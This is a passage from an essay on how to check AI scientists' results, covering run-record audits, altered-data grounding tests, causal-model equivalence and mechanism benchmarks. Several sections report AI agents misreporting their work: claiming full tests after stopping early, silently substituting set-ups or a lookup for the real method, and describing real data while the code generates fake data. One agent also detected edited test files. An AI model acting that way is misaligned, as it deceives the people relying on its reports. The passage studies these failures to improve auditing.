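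All the proposals in TASTE were for experiments, yet researchers at first agreed about them hardly more often than chance. Carlsmith's optimism is about research that produces results, and a proposal has none yet, so judging it is closer to conceptual work. In transcripts of the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and experiments could settle many of these. They could not settle another 21%, which came from different views of how much importance, novelty and ease should count.

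Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, asks how scientists come to agree on truths nobody knew beforehand. Much of his answer is that they can look at outcomes, since some ideas solve real problems or predict experiments correctly and others don't. He adds that people also make progress by working on a problem in good faith for a long time and sharing what they find, and that markets reward good forecasts before the outcome is known. He is more sceptical of peer review, because researchers can learn to please reviewers instead of finding the truth.

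The history of science supports the emphasis on outcomes. Astronomers stopped arguing about an unseen planet beyond Uranus once they had seen Neptune. But outcomes correct a field only if people collect and report them. Social scientists could have repeated one another's studies at any time, yet when the SCORE project did so, about half of the papers failed to replicate. Negative results are also scarce in print. Bao and colleagues found that 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science from 2010 to 2025 contained no statement that an effect or difference was absent.

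The prediction markets that Gordon and colleagues studied were right about 73% of replications, so researchers' bets did carry information about results that didn't exist yet. But those bets could be settled only because someone ran the replications, and a market on a purely conceptual question would have no result to settle its bets. Mathematicians and philosophers make progress without experiments, but mathematicians have proofs, and philosophers still disagree about many of their oldest questions.

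If outcomes matter this much, AI systems should do better on research tasks that an experiment can score, and there is some evidence that they do. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight problems in AI development, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same result, although the confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Anthropic built agents that propose a fix for one alignment failure at a time, train a small model with it and keep improving the fix against safety benchmarks. The benchmark scores, not a person's opinion, determine whether a fix counts as working.

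TasteVal and TASTE set different tasks, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that outcomes caused it. Research of this kind also depends on the score measuring the right thing. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to choose which scores are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

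For questions like that, Carlsmith suggests looking at both the answer and the process that produced it. Someone who can't check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because competent physicists wrote it and had no reason to mislead. The equivalent for an AI system is evidence about how it works and how it behaves on questions whose answers people can check.

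## Checking how the system reached its answer

A correct answer can come from analysing the data, from memory or from luck. If a checker can't test the result directly, or suspects that the system had memorised it, how the system reached its answer is useful evidence. The checker can read an AI scientist's record of its searches, code, results and comments. The checker can also change the data, run the system again and see whether the answer changes.

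### Reading the record of a run

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of these runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer. It then linked related steps, for example a test to its result and that result to the hypothesis it affected. The study counted a result as ignored by the agent if it had no link to any later step.

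By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a hypothesis after getting evidence against it in 26%. The software around the model accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

A record counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored even one result, so the figure can be high even when agents use most of their results. An agent that used 95% of its results would ignore at least one in 68% of records containing 22 results (1 − 0.95²² = 0.68). The chance of ignoring at least one result rises with the number of results, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its records, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in 35%.

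The 26% isn't a success rate either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. A contradiction that leads to no revision and no alternative hypothesis is a more direct sign of trouble. This happened in 23% of Claude's records, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

The labels are also an imperfect reference standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, and three experts who reviewed its work on 25 records agreed with 95.7% of it. But it was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and each missing link makes a result look ignored. In one published example, an agent received a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one. It wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on a certain chemical group, then kept guessing structures one by one. The labelling model counted the list as ignored, though "badly used" might be fairer. The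 paper's appendix also gives two conflicting figures for how often Claude revised refuted hypotheses, 41% of records in one place and 4% in another. The study is good evidence that these agents often fail to use their results, but its exact rates are uncertain.

Agents may also revise their beliefs without recording it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent built around planning spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating how its beliefs had changed. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to tie every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, which would make later records easier to check.

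### Newer models on a problem with a known answer

The three models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on simulated organisms. Each organism is a network of 20 invented genes with one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can block or boost genes and observe the effect on three traits before it names the fault. The team can simulate every possible fault and experiment, so it can calculate which results separate the true fault from others with the same symptoms, and score the agent without an AI judge.

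Experiments could rule out at least one such rival in 43 of the 60 organisms. In sessions on these organisms, agents obtained at least one deciding result 91% of the time, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions with such a result. One deciding result wasn't always enough to identify the fault, because some organisms had several rivals that needed separate experiments. But agents typically ran 16 more experiments after the first deciding one, so they had time to follow it up.

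To find out what went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records with different amounts of help.

| Help given with the record | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Two candidate faults, and the result each one predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two candidate faults only | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The models could find a deciding result among about 22 experiments if they knew what each hypothesis predicted, but they were much worse at working out the predictions themselves. So when a record seems to show that an agent ignored evidence, the agent may have been unable to interpret it.

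Agents that had turned the faulty gene or signal both up and down identified it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that had tested only one direction. This doesn't prove that testing both directions helps, because agents that already suspected the right gene or signal may have tested it more thoroughly. Still, a checker can reasonably ask for the opposite test when the record shows a test in only one direction.

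### Whether the code ran the experiment described

A report can describe an experiment that the code never ran. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing system, ABE-Ralph, and a study of 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. The system first lists what the original paper requires, including the dataset, the parts of the model and the methods to compare. After the run, it checks the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code. By the paper's measure, 93% of attempts ran successfully, but only 13 of the 30 passed all three checks without shortcuts. The other 17 had one or more of the faults below.

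| Fault | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early but claimed a full test | 16 | It tested one of three required set-ups |
| It changed the set-up without saying so | 6 | A download failed, so it trained a model from scratch instead of starting from a trained one |
| It replaced the core of the method | 5 | A text generator failed, so it looked up exact matches and still got matching scores |
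| It worked at too small a scale, which reversed the conclusion | 4 | Simple networks beat the design that the paper had found to be better |
| It saved correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 | An automatic check couldn't find the scores |

The lookup is the most serious of these examples because its scores looked right, while the misnamed numbers are a formatting problem. Many agents stopped early because they ran out of memory or time, so a larger computing budget might have prevented some of the faults. The numerical check treats the published result as correct, so an agent that followed a paper's method faithfully would fail if that result was wrong.

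*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research. In one, the coding agent hit computing limits after completing only 1% of its training steps. It then rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard method instead of the one under study. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes another mismatch to look for, in which the report names a real dataset but the code generates artificial data.

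In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) check whether cited sources support the idea, whether the code matches the described method, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. They call a mismatch "claim drift" if it remains while the system still presents the claim as supported. In one project, the plan was to add corrections to an existing traffic forecasting model, but the first version replaced the model altogether. Their AI scientist, XCIENTIST, records all three links. The table adds up the paper's published counts for XCIENTIST and three other systems.

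| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Links checked | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches | 3 (1%) | 14 (4%) |
| Too little evidence to decide | 26 (7%) | 172 (50%) |
| Undecided links that a wider search found to be mismatches | 1 | 34 |
| Undecided links that a wider search found to be supported | 22 | 113 |

Wang and colleagues' main measure counts undecided links together with confirmed mismatches, so most of XCIENTIST's advantage on it comes from better record-keeping. After a wider search, about two-thirds of the other systems' undecided links were supported, which shows that a missing record is weak evidence of a false claim. XCIENTIST then had 4 known mismatches (1%) and the other systems had 48 (14%). That gap is large, but the systems were making different claims, and an AI model did the wider search. When people reviewed 20 of the audited links, they changed six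 verdicts.

The newest models have also faced an audit of this kind. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 open research problems and asks for a paper on each. An AI judge checks, among other things, whether the reported numbers trace to recorded results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the results for nine agents and found that 21 of their 135 papers passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4, while six agents had none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a second judge using Opus 5.5 ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to come only from a judge favouring its own developer, but the pass rate depends heavily on which model is the judge.

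Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, so searching the files for each number would miss most of these errors. The team's stricter program also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they also found support for more than half of those it didn't certify.

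Auditors make mistakes too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project whose organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong, because their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Changing the evidence

A record can be complete and accurate without showing whether the data determined the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by editing the data and running the same agents again. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and followed these steps:

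1. Choose a question that one statistic can decide, and fix that statistic in advance.
2. Check that the original data support the answer key.
3. Make versions of the data that preserve, withdraw or reverse the evidence, and recalculate the statistic on each.
4. Run the agent afresh on every version, with the same prompt and no web access.
5. Compare its answers.

One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Zhang and Li ran five agents three times each and a sixth once, for 16 runs on each version.

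| Version of the data | Edit | Answer the data support | Answers from 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Preserved | Cells and genes reordered, identifiers renamed | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 PECAM1, 3 of them with a warning that the data couldn't decide |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 5 PAX7, 11 PECAM1 |

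After PECAM1 was deleted, Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". It could rule out the other three genes because they are well-known markers of other cells.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly and also responds to both harmful edits. Let E be the original data, W the version with the evidence withdrawn, and R the reversed version. Let a(·) be the agent's answer on a given version, k the original answer key, and k′ the answer that R supports. flag(W) means the agent says the question can't be decided from W.

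EGA = Pr[a(E) = k and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = k′]

In the example, only three runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, met every condition. EGA is therefore 3/16, or 19%, although every run got the original question right.

Across the 18 questions, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without it. Their EGA was 41%. They followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs. Edits that preserved the evidence left 98% of answers unchanged, the same share as running the agents again, so random variation doesn't explain the answer changes after other edits. With only 18 questions, the figures for single models are rough. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversed evidence is 39% to 80%.

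The answer format explains part of the low EGA. The questions had no "can't tell" option, although agents could report a lack of support in a separate field. When Zhang and Li added such an option, the agents chose it in 57% of runs where evidence had been withdrawn and never on the original data.

To test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes.

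| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough, but they often overruled their findings when they recognised the genes. Prior knowledge is probably the main reason they did this, but it may not be the only one, because hiding the gene names may also have removed other clues.

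The second step also exposed problems in the answer key. A single statistic could decide 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the key. In one, two cell types tied; in another, a relevant gene was missing from the files; and in the other two, a different gene fitted the question better than the one in the key. On these questions, an agent that analysed the data properly could score lower than one that remembered the published paper. Four out of 22 is 18%, but the 22 are too few and too unusual to estimate an error rate for the whole benchmark.

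Ordinary scoring doesn't detect answers that ignore the data. In tests where the evidence had been reversed, nearly nine times in ten a run that followed the evidence scored lower against the original answer key than one that ignored it. An AI judge that read the record did no better. When Zhang and Li told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support, the runs that followed the evidence scored higher about eight times in ten.

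### Why a single run can't establish grounding

Zhang and Li prove that no evaluation of a single run on the original data can determine whether the answer is grounded in the evidence. Any record and answer produced from those data could have come from either of two agents. If the evidence were reversed, one would change its answer and the other would keep it. Only the first is grounded, but a judge who sees just the original run has the same information about both and must give them the same score.

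The proof rules out certainty, but a record can still be good evidence. If an agent writes that it answered from memory, the checker has a strong reason to doubt that the data mattered. The same argument limits the altered-data test, because two agents can agree on every version tested and differ on the next. Testing more kinds of edits makes the checker less likely to miss such a difference.

### When prior knowledge should win

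A good scientist doesn't abandon a well-established fact because of one odd dataset. Suppose earlier work makes it 1,000 times as probable that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells as that PAX7 does. A labelling error might produce the reversed pattern 1% of the time if PECAM1 is the right marker, while the pattern might appear 90% of the time if PAX7 is. The new data would cut the odds in favour of PECAM1 from 1,000:1 to about 11:1, which still leaves a probability of about 92% that it is the right marker. In Zhang and Li's experiment, an agent that suspected an error in the file would have been correct.

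One run by Claude Sonnet 5 shows this kind of judgement. The question was about RHO, a gene known to be active in the eye's rod cells, but the edited data showed it active mainly in cone cells. Sonnet reported the conflict, concluded that the RHO column was probably mislabelled and said it had based its answer on known biology instead of the data. A reader could check that reasoning and decide whether to accept it. Zhang and Li say EGA doesn't penalise prior knowledge, but EGA counts this run as a failure.

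However, most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than the rest (67%). An established fact is a good reason to distrust a strange result, but a vague expectation about cell proportions is a much weaker reason. An agent that overrules any data that contradict its expectations also can't discover that an expectation is wrong.

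A fairer score would separate agents that follow the reversed evidence, those that keep their answer and explain the conflict, and those that keep it without comment. Hiding the names would also help when the aim is to measure analytical skill. On the ten gene questions, Opus 5.5 followed the reversed evidence less often than Haiku 4.5 with real names (60% versus 70%), but more often with hidden names (100% versus 83%). Opus 5.5's lower score with real names therefore probably reflects stronger prior knowledge rather than weaker analysis.

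### Whether good conduct makes a claim true

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the way current agents work can't justify the knowledge they produce. But someone else can still justify an agent's claim by testing it. A successful experiment is evidence that a drug works, even if a careless agent proposed it, and whether or not science has a fixed set of norms for conduct.

A system can follow its data exactly and still give a wrong answer. On a synthetic problem, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. When Zhang and Li swapped the groups, its estimate changed to −1.87. The sign reversed as it should, but both estimates were 22% off. Similarly, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program can show that a number came from the right run, but not that the run was a sound experiment.

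Good conduct can make a claim more likely to be true. Suppose 60 of 100 reports reach the right conclusion, and an audit of how the system worked passes 80% of those and 40% of the other 40. It passes 64 reports, of which 48 (75%) are right. Of the 36 that fail, 12 are also right, so a failed audit is a reason to look further but doesn't refute the claim.

Whether a real audit works this well depends on what it measures. In Gogleva and colleagues' experiments, the same model's diagnoses were no better when it ran more tests than usual, but they were better when it tested the true cause in both directions. The best-performing model in Ríos-García and colleagues' study had one of the highest rates of ignored evidence. Before relying on an audit, a checker should try it on claims already known to be right or wrong and see whether the claims that pass are right more often than those that fail.

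An audit also makes errors easier to find, even if it provides little evidence about which claims are true. If the report links a number to the run that produced it, a checker can spot a wrong run in minutes without repeating the experiment.

The record will become less useful if developers reward agents for how it looks. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest training agents on measures of reasoning, which could improve the reasoning or merely teach agents to write that they considered the evidence. A test that changes the data is harder to fool, because the agent has to change its answer and not just its explanation. But an agent could learn to recognise edited files. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent detected a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file, and they had to rewrite every file, including the originals, in the same format.

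## Checking explanations and mechanisms

An AI system can use its data properly, predict well and still give the wrong explanation, because different mechanisms (the processes that produce a pattern) can lead to the same predictions. A checker therefore needs tests where their predictions differ.

### Two causal models that fit the same data

Suppose riverbanks with deeper soil have more grass. Deep soil may help grass grow, or grass roots may keep the soil from washing away. Let X be soil depth and Y grass cover, each measured from its average in convenient units. In *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference*, Eslami (2026) works through two models that can represent these explanations.

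- Model A (soil causes grass): X has variance 1, and Y = 0.8X + noise with variance 1.
- Model B (grass causes soil): Y has variance 1.64, and X = 0.488Y + noise with variance 0.61.

In both models, the cause and the noise are normally distributed and independent of each other. X has variance 1, Y has variance 1.64, and their covariance is 0.8. Those numbers and the averages completely determine a joint normal distribution, so every possible set of observations has the same probability under both models. For a bank with a soil depth of 2, both predict a grass cover of 1.6 with the same margin of error, and surveying more banks would not favour either model.

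Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, give the general rule for reversing a straight-line model with normal noise. If the slope from X to Y is α, the slope from Y to X in the reversed model is:

β = α var(X) / (α² var(X) + var(noise)) = 0.8 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.488

The models' predictions differ once somebody changes one of the variables by hand, for example by bringing in soil to raise the depth to 2 on randomly chosen banks, or by planting grass to raise the cover to 2.

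| Explanation | Average grass cover after setting soil depth to 2 | Average soil depth after setting grass cover to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soil causes grass (model A) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Grass causes soil (model B) | 0 | 0.98 |
| A third factor causes both | 0 | 0 |

With ten banks, the average grass cover would have a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4, which is small enough to tell 1.6 from 0. A result near 0 would count against model A but wouldn't establish model B, because a gentle slope might favour both soil and grass. To establish B, the team would also have to plant grass and measure the soil. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the more familiar example of a barometer, where moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

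Observations alone can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other if the relation is curved or the noise isn't normally distributed. One method fits a curve in each direction and checks whether the leftover errors are independent of the supposed cause, which usually happens only in the true direction. Mooij and colleagues tried such methods on 100 real pairs, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. It assumed that no third factor caused both variables. A causal claim that an AI system bases only on observations of two variables therefore needs an experiment.

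Experimental results can also be disputed. Suppose grass cover rises after the team adds soil, and a defender of model B replies that the soil contained grass seeds. In that case the team would have changed the grass directly, and the result would not refute model B. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) analyses this version of Duhem's problem. If people use a model's own definition of an intervention to decide which actions count as one, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observations. The team can avoid this by fixing the procedure in advance, for instance by requiring seed-free soil and testing a sample of it.

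### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits has also learned the force law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

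The team then gave the trained model new tasks with few examples and examined how it filled in the rest. In 100 of these tasks, the right answer was a simple function of the quantities in Newton's theory: the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that relied on those quantities would give similar answers for systems in which they were similar. The trained model often gave different answers for nearly identical systems and similar answers for very different ones.

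Another task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet. After training on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the remaining forces poorly. The team also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². One of the formulas was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

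For comparison, the team gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions in all five samples, so the test could have found the law if the transformer had followed it. The transformer's training included two true forces from every test orbit. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so a model that used Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from those two. It could have done this without knowing the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from positions because it hardly affects the planet's own orbit.

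The strange formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence that the model contains five laws of its own, because symbolic regression returns a formula even for erratic numbers. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, ten true forces from each of five orbits without saying what the numbers represented. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, although their training texts must have covered Newton's law.

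Similar tests with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn what their training rewards, which is only the detail needed to predict next moves. Models that nearly always predicted legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one.

The result for orbits depends partly on the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues coded each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so the network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary numbers and simpler simulated orbits. They measured how well they could read different quantities from the network's internal signals, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

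| Positions the network could use | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given the planet's last 100 positions seems to have fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and it predicted more accurately than the network that computed forces. A checker who chose the model with the lower error would therefore have chosen the one further from Newton's explanation. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations. One could test this by giving the planet a sudden push, because a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using points from the old orbit.

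### Agents in worlds with altered laws

Synthetic Universes, a benchmark from September 2026, scores prediction and explanation separately. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built six kinds of simulated world, each with a familiar version and one with a slightly altered law. Each version has five random starting points, for a total of 60 planned runs. The altered laws make the data conflict with what a model learned in training, as do the edited datasets used to test evidence grounding.

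In each run, a Claude Code agent with Python tools received a table of observations with neutral names and had to report a law. A program used that law to predict the rest of the motion and a second motion from a new start. The law passed if its error on each prediction stayed within 10% of a fixed scale. A separate program compared the reported formula with the one that generated the data.

Chauhan reports the first 23 runs, one of which crashed. Two of the other 22 were in familiar worlds, and the agent passed both tests each time. The table shows the 20 runs in altered worlds.

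| World | Change to the law | Predicted well | Recovered the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Force falls with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Resistance grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | Force grows with stretch to the power 1.3 instead of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | The restoring force is stronger at wide angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
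| Two other kinds | Altered conservation and interaction rules | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The altered gravity is clearly detectable in the data. If the orbit is nearly circular and the force falls with distance to the power *p*, a planet turns through 360°/√(3 − *p*) between one closest approach and the next. That is 360° for *p* = 2 and about 430° for *p* = 2.3, so under the altered gravity the closest point moves forward by about 70° each time. In one run, the agent used this movement to reject the familiar exponent of 2 and estimated 2.30.

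Long orbit forecasts are still hard because small errors add up. If the forecast moves a planet 0.5% too fast, the planet's predicted position is off by 18° after ten orbits. Chauhan considers this a plausible reason for the failed predictions but hasn't tested it. Testing it would mean keeping the reported formula, refitting its constants and running the forecast again.

Drag has the opposite effect on errors, because objects slow down under either law and their paths become alike. In one run, the agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 but reported ordinary linear drag because it was simpler. Its errors were 2.3% and 8.4% of the scale, so it passed. A faster start would have exposed the mistake, because at ten times the speed, the fraction of speed lost per second stays the same under linear drag but rises about fourfold (10^0.6) under the altered law.

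The study ran one agent five times per law, which is too few runs to estimate how often each failure occurs. It included only two runs in familiar worlds, too few to show whether memory of the familiar laws caused the failures. But each kind of failure occurred several times, so neither score can replace the other.

### MechHypoBench and its consequence scores

The formula checker in Synthetic Universes needs an equation, but most explanations in biology or chemistry are in words. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, describe MechHypoBench, an October 2026 benchmark that scores such explanations by what they imply. Its 300 tasks draw on mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields and on 150 real datasets. The team made and scored each task as follows:

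1. People and a language model extract a mechanism from a paper and turn it into a set of linked processes with equations and numbers.
2. The team pairs it with an unrelated dataset. The dataset supplies the conditions, and the mechanism generates the outcomes, with added noise.
3. An agent sees part of the result, with the paper's technical terms replaced, and writes a hypothesis about the mechanism.
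4. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and some pairs of withheld conditions that differ in one respect. For each pair, it gives the probabilities that the outcome falls, stays the same or rises.
5. A program compares these probabilities with the outcomes that the mechanism produces.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a reaction slows down because molecules gradually block the catalyst's surface. The interpreting model might give a cleaner surface an 80% chance of raising the outcome, a 15% chance of leaving it unchanged and a 5% chance of lowering it. If the outcome rises, the hypothesis gets the point and a penalty of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If it falls, the hypothesis gets no point and a penalty of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The table shows the average share of points.

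| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The second row is the fairest target for an agent that writes in words, since a correct description can leave some outcomes open. On the hard tasks, Claude Code scored below a mechanism borrowed from a different task. These tasks were designed so that a simple model that considers one variable at a time gets at least six of ten comparisons wrong, so an agent that reports only single-variable patterns would score 40% or less. But the borrowed mechanisms were more often confidently wrong, with an average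 penalty of 3.1 compared with 1.9 for Claude Code. Missing answers also lowered the agents' scores, because Xie and colleagues scored them as if there were no hypothesis, and the general-purpose agents left between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks without a valid answer.

Two of the agents scored 10 points higher when the team gave them summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions. Part of the difficulty is therefore finding the patterns that need explaining.

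Even if a paper was wrong about nature, its mechanism is still the true one within its task, because it generated the outcomes. The scoring does depend on the conversion into equations making scientific sense, and the numbers don't reproduce the original experiments. Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds checked the tasks, and the team rebuilt 17 mechanisms after their comments. The scoring also depends on the interpreting model reading every hypothesis fairly. Because the scoring tests only the direction of each change, two different mechanisms that imply the same directions get the same score.

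### The order of checks

For example, an AI system might claim that paying farmers to stop ploughing riverbanks brings back grass because the soil no longer washes away. A rival explanation is that the farmers spent the money on fences that kept cattle out.

The checker should first derive a prediction that separates the rival explanations. Both predict more grass on paid land, so finding it there doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ for paid land without fences. If grass has an 80% chance of returning there under the soil explanation and a 10% chance under the fence explanation, its return multiplies the odds in favour of the soil explanation by eight. With chances of 80% and 75%, the odds would hardly change. AI agents often need help at this step, as the tests on simulated organisms showed.

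A team can then intervene by randomly assigning each bank to get a fence, an end to ploughing, both, or neither. If both the soil and the fences matter, the team can measure how much each contributes and whether they work better together.

The checker then tests the explanation under new conditions, where the mechanism should matter more or less than it did in the original ones. On flat banks, little soil washes away even with ploughing, so the soil explanation predicts little benefit from stopping it. Such a test is useful only if rival explanations predict different results under the new conditions. Chauhan's drag test used a new starting point, but the wrong law still passed.

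Finally, each link in the chain needs its own evidence. The team would measure whether less soil washes away after ploughing stops, whether the soil then gets deeper, and whether deeper soil brings more grass. Models A and B differ on the last link, so measuring soil and grass together isn't enough. On some unploughed banks, the team could remove soil as fast as it used to wash away. If the grass still returns there, deeper soil isn't needed to explain its return.

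### Worlds whose truth someone wrote

In a simulation, a checker can know the mechanism exactly and repeat any intervention easily. But the answer key can be wrong, because its author may not have noticed everything the program does. In one of Chauhan's worlds, agents kept finding that *sv*² stayed constant. They were right, but this was not an intended part of the design. Chauhan therefore kept those runs in the overall counts but drew no conclusions about mechanisms from them.

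The designer of a simulated world also chooses the relevant variables in advance, and no broken sensor or unsuspected cause affects the data unless the designer adds one. MechHypoBench takes its conditions from real datasets, which adds some of the untidiness of real sampling, but an equation still produces every outcome. Good results in such worlds are therefore weak evidence that an agent can explain a real cell or river.

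Poor results are easier to generalize to real problems, though not automatically. An agent that can't find a simple law in clean data will probably struggle with messy data. But it might do better when it has the names and background knowledge that come with real problems, which these benchmarks remove on purpose. A laboratory could reduce the gap between benchmarks and real problems by building a mechanism physically, for instance as an electronic circuit or a set of engineered genes. The laboratory would still know the design, and the agent would have to deal with real noise and faults.

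### The instrumentalist reply

Instrumentalists see theories as tools for prediction. They hold that an explanation can offer nothing more than a model that correctly predicts the result of every intervention. This standard is strict enough to reject whichever of models A and B is wrong about adding soil, and to reject linear drag, whose predictions fail at high speed.

The instrumentalist view is harder to assess when two models also agree about interventions. Grass cover may depend on soil and a dozen unmeasured causes. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model that replaces the dozen with a single noise term gives the same results for all observations of soil and grass and for every intervention on either. An instrumentalist would say that listing the dozen causes adds nothing. But if one of them is rainfall, a team can measure it and irrigate some of the banks, and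 only the longer model predicts the effect on the grass. Models are equivalent only for a particular set of variables and interventions, and new instruments enlarge that set.

Nobody can try every intervention, and people mostly want explanations for the ones they haven't tried. An instrumentalist can fairly answer that irrigation is just another intervention to predict, but a correct mechanism is one of the best reasons to expect a prediction to hold in a new place. It also makes errors easier to fix. An agent that has the right exponent for gravity and a slightly wrong constant fails the same forecast as an agent that doesn't know the law, but a physicist could correct the first agent's answer by refitting one number.

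Prediction under intervention also depends on causal assumptions. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that people first have to agree on which actions count as which interventions. For example, to decide that a team changed only the soil, someone has to know what else makes grass grow.
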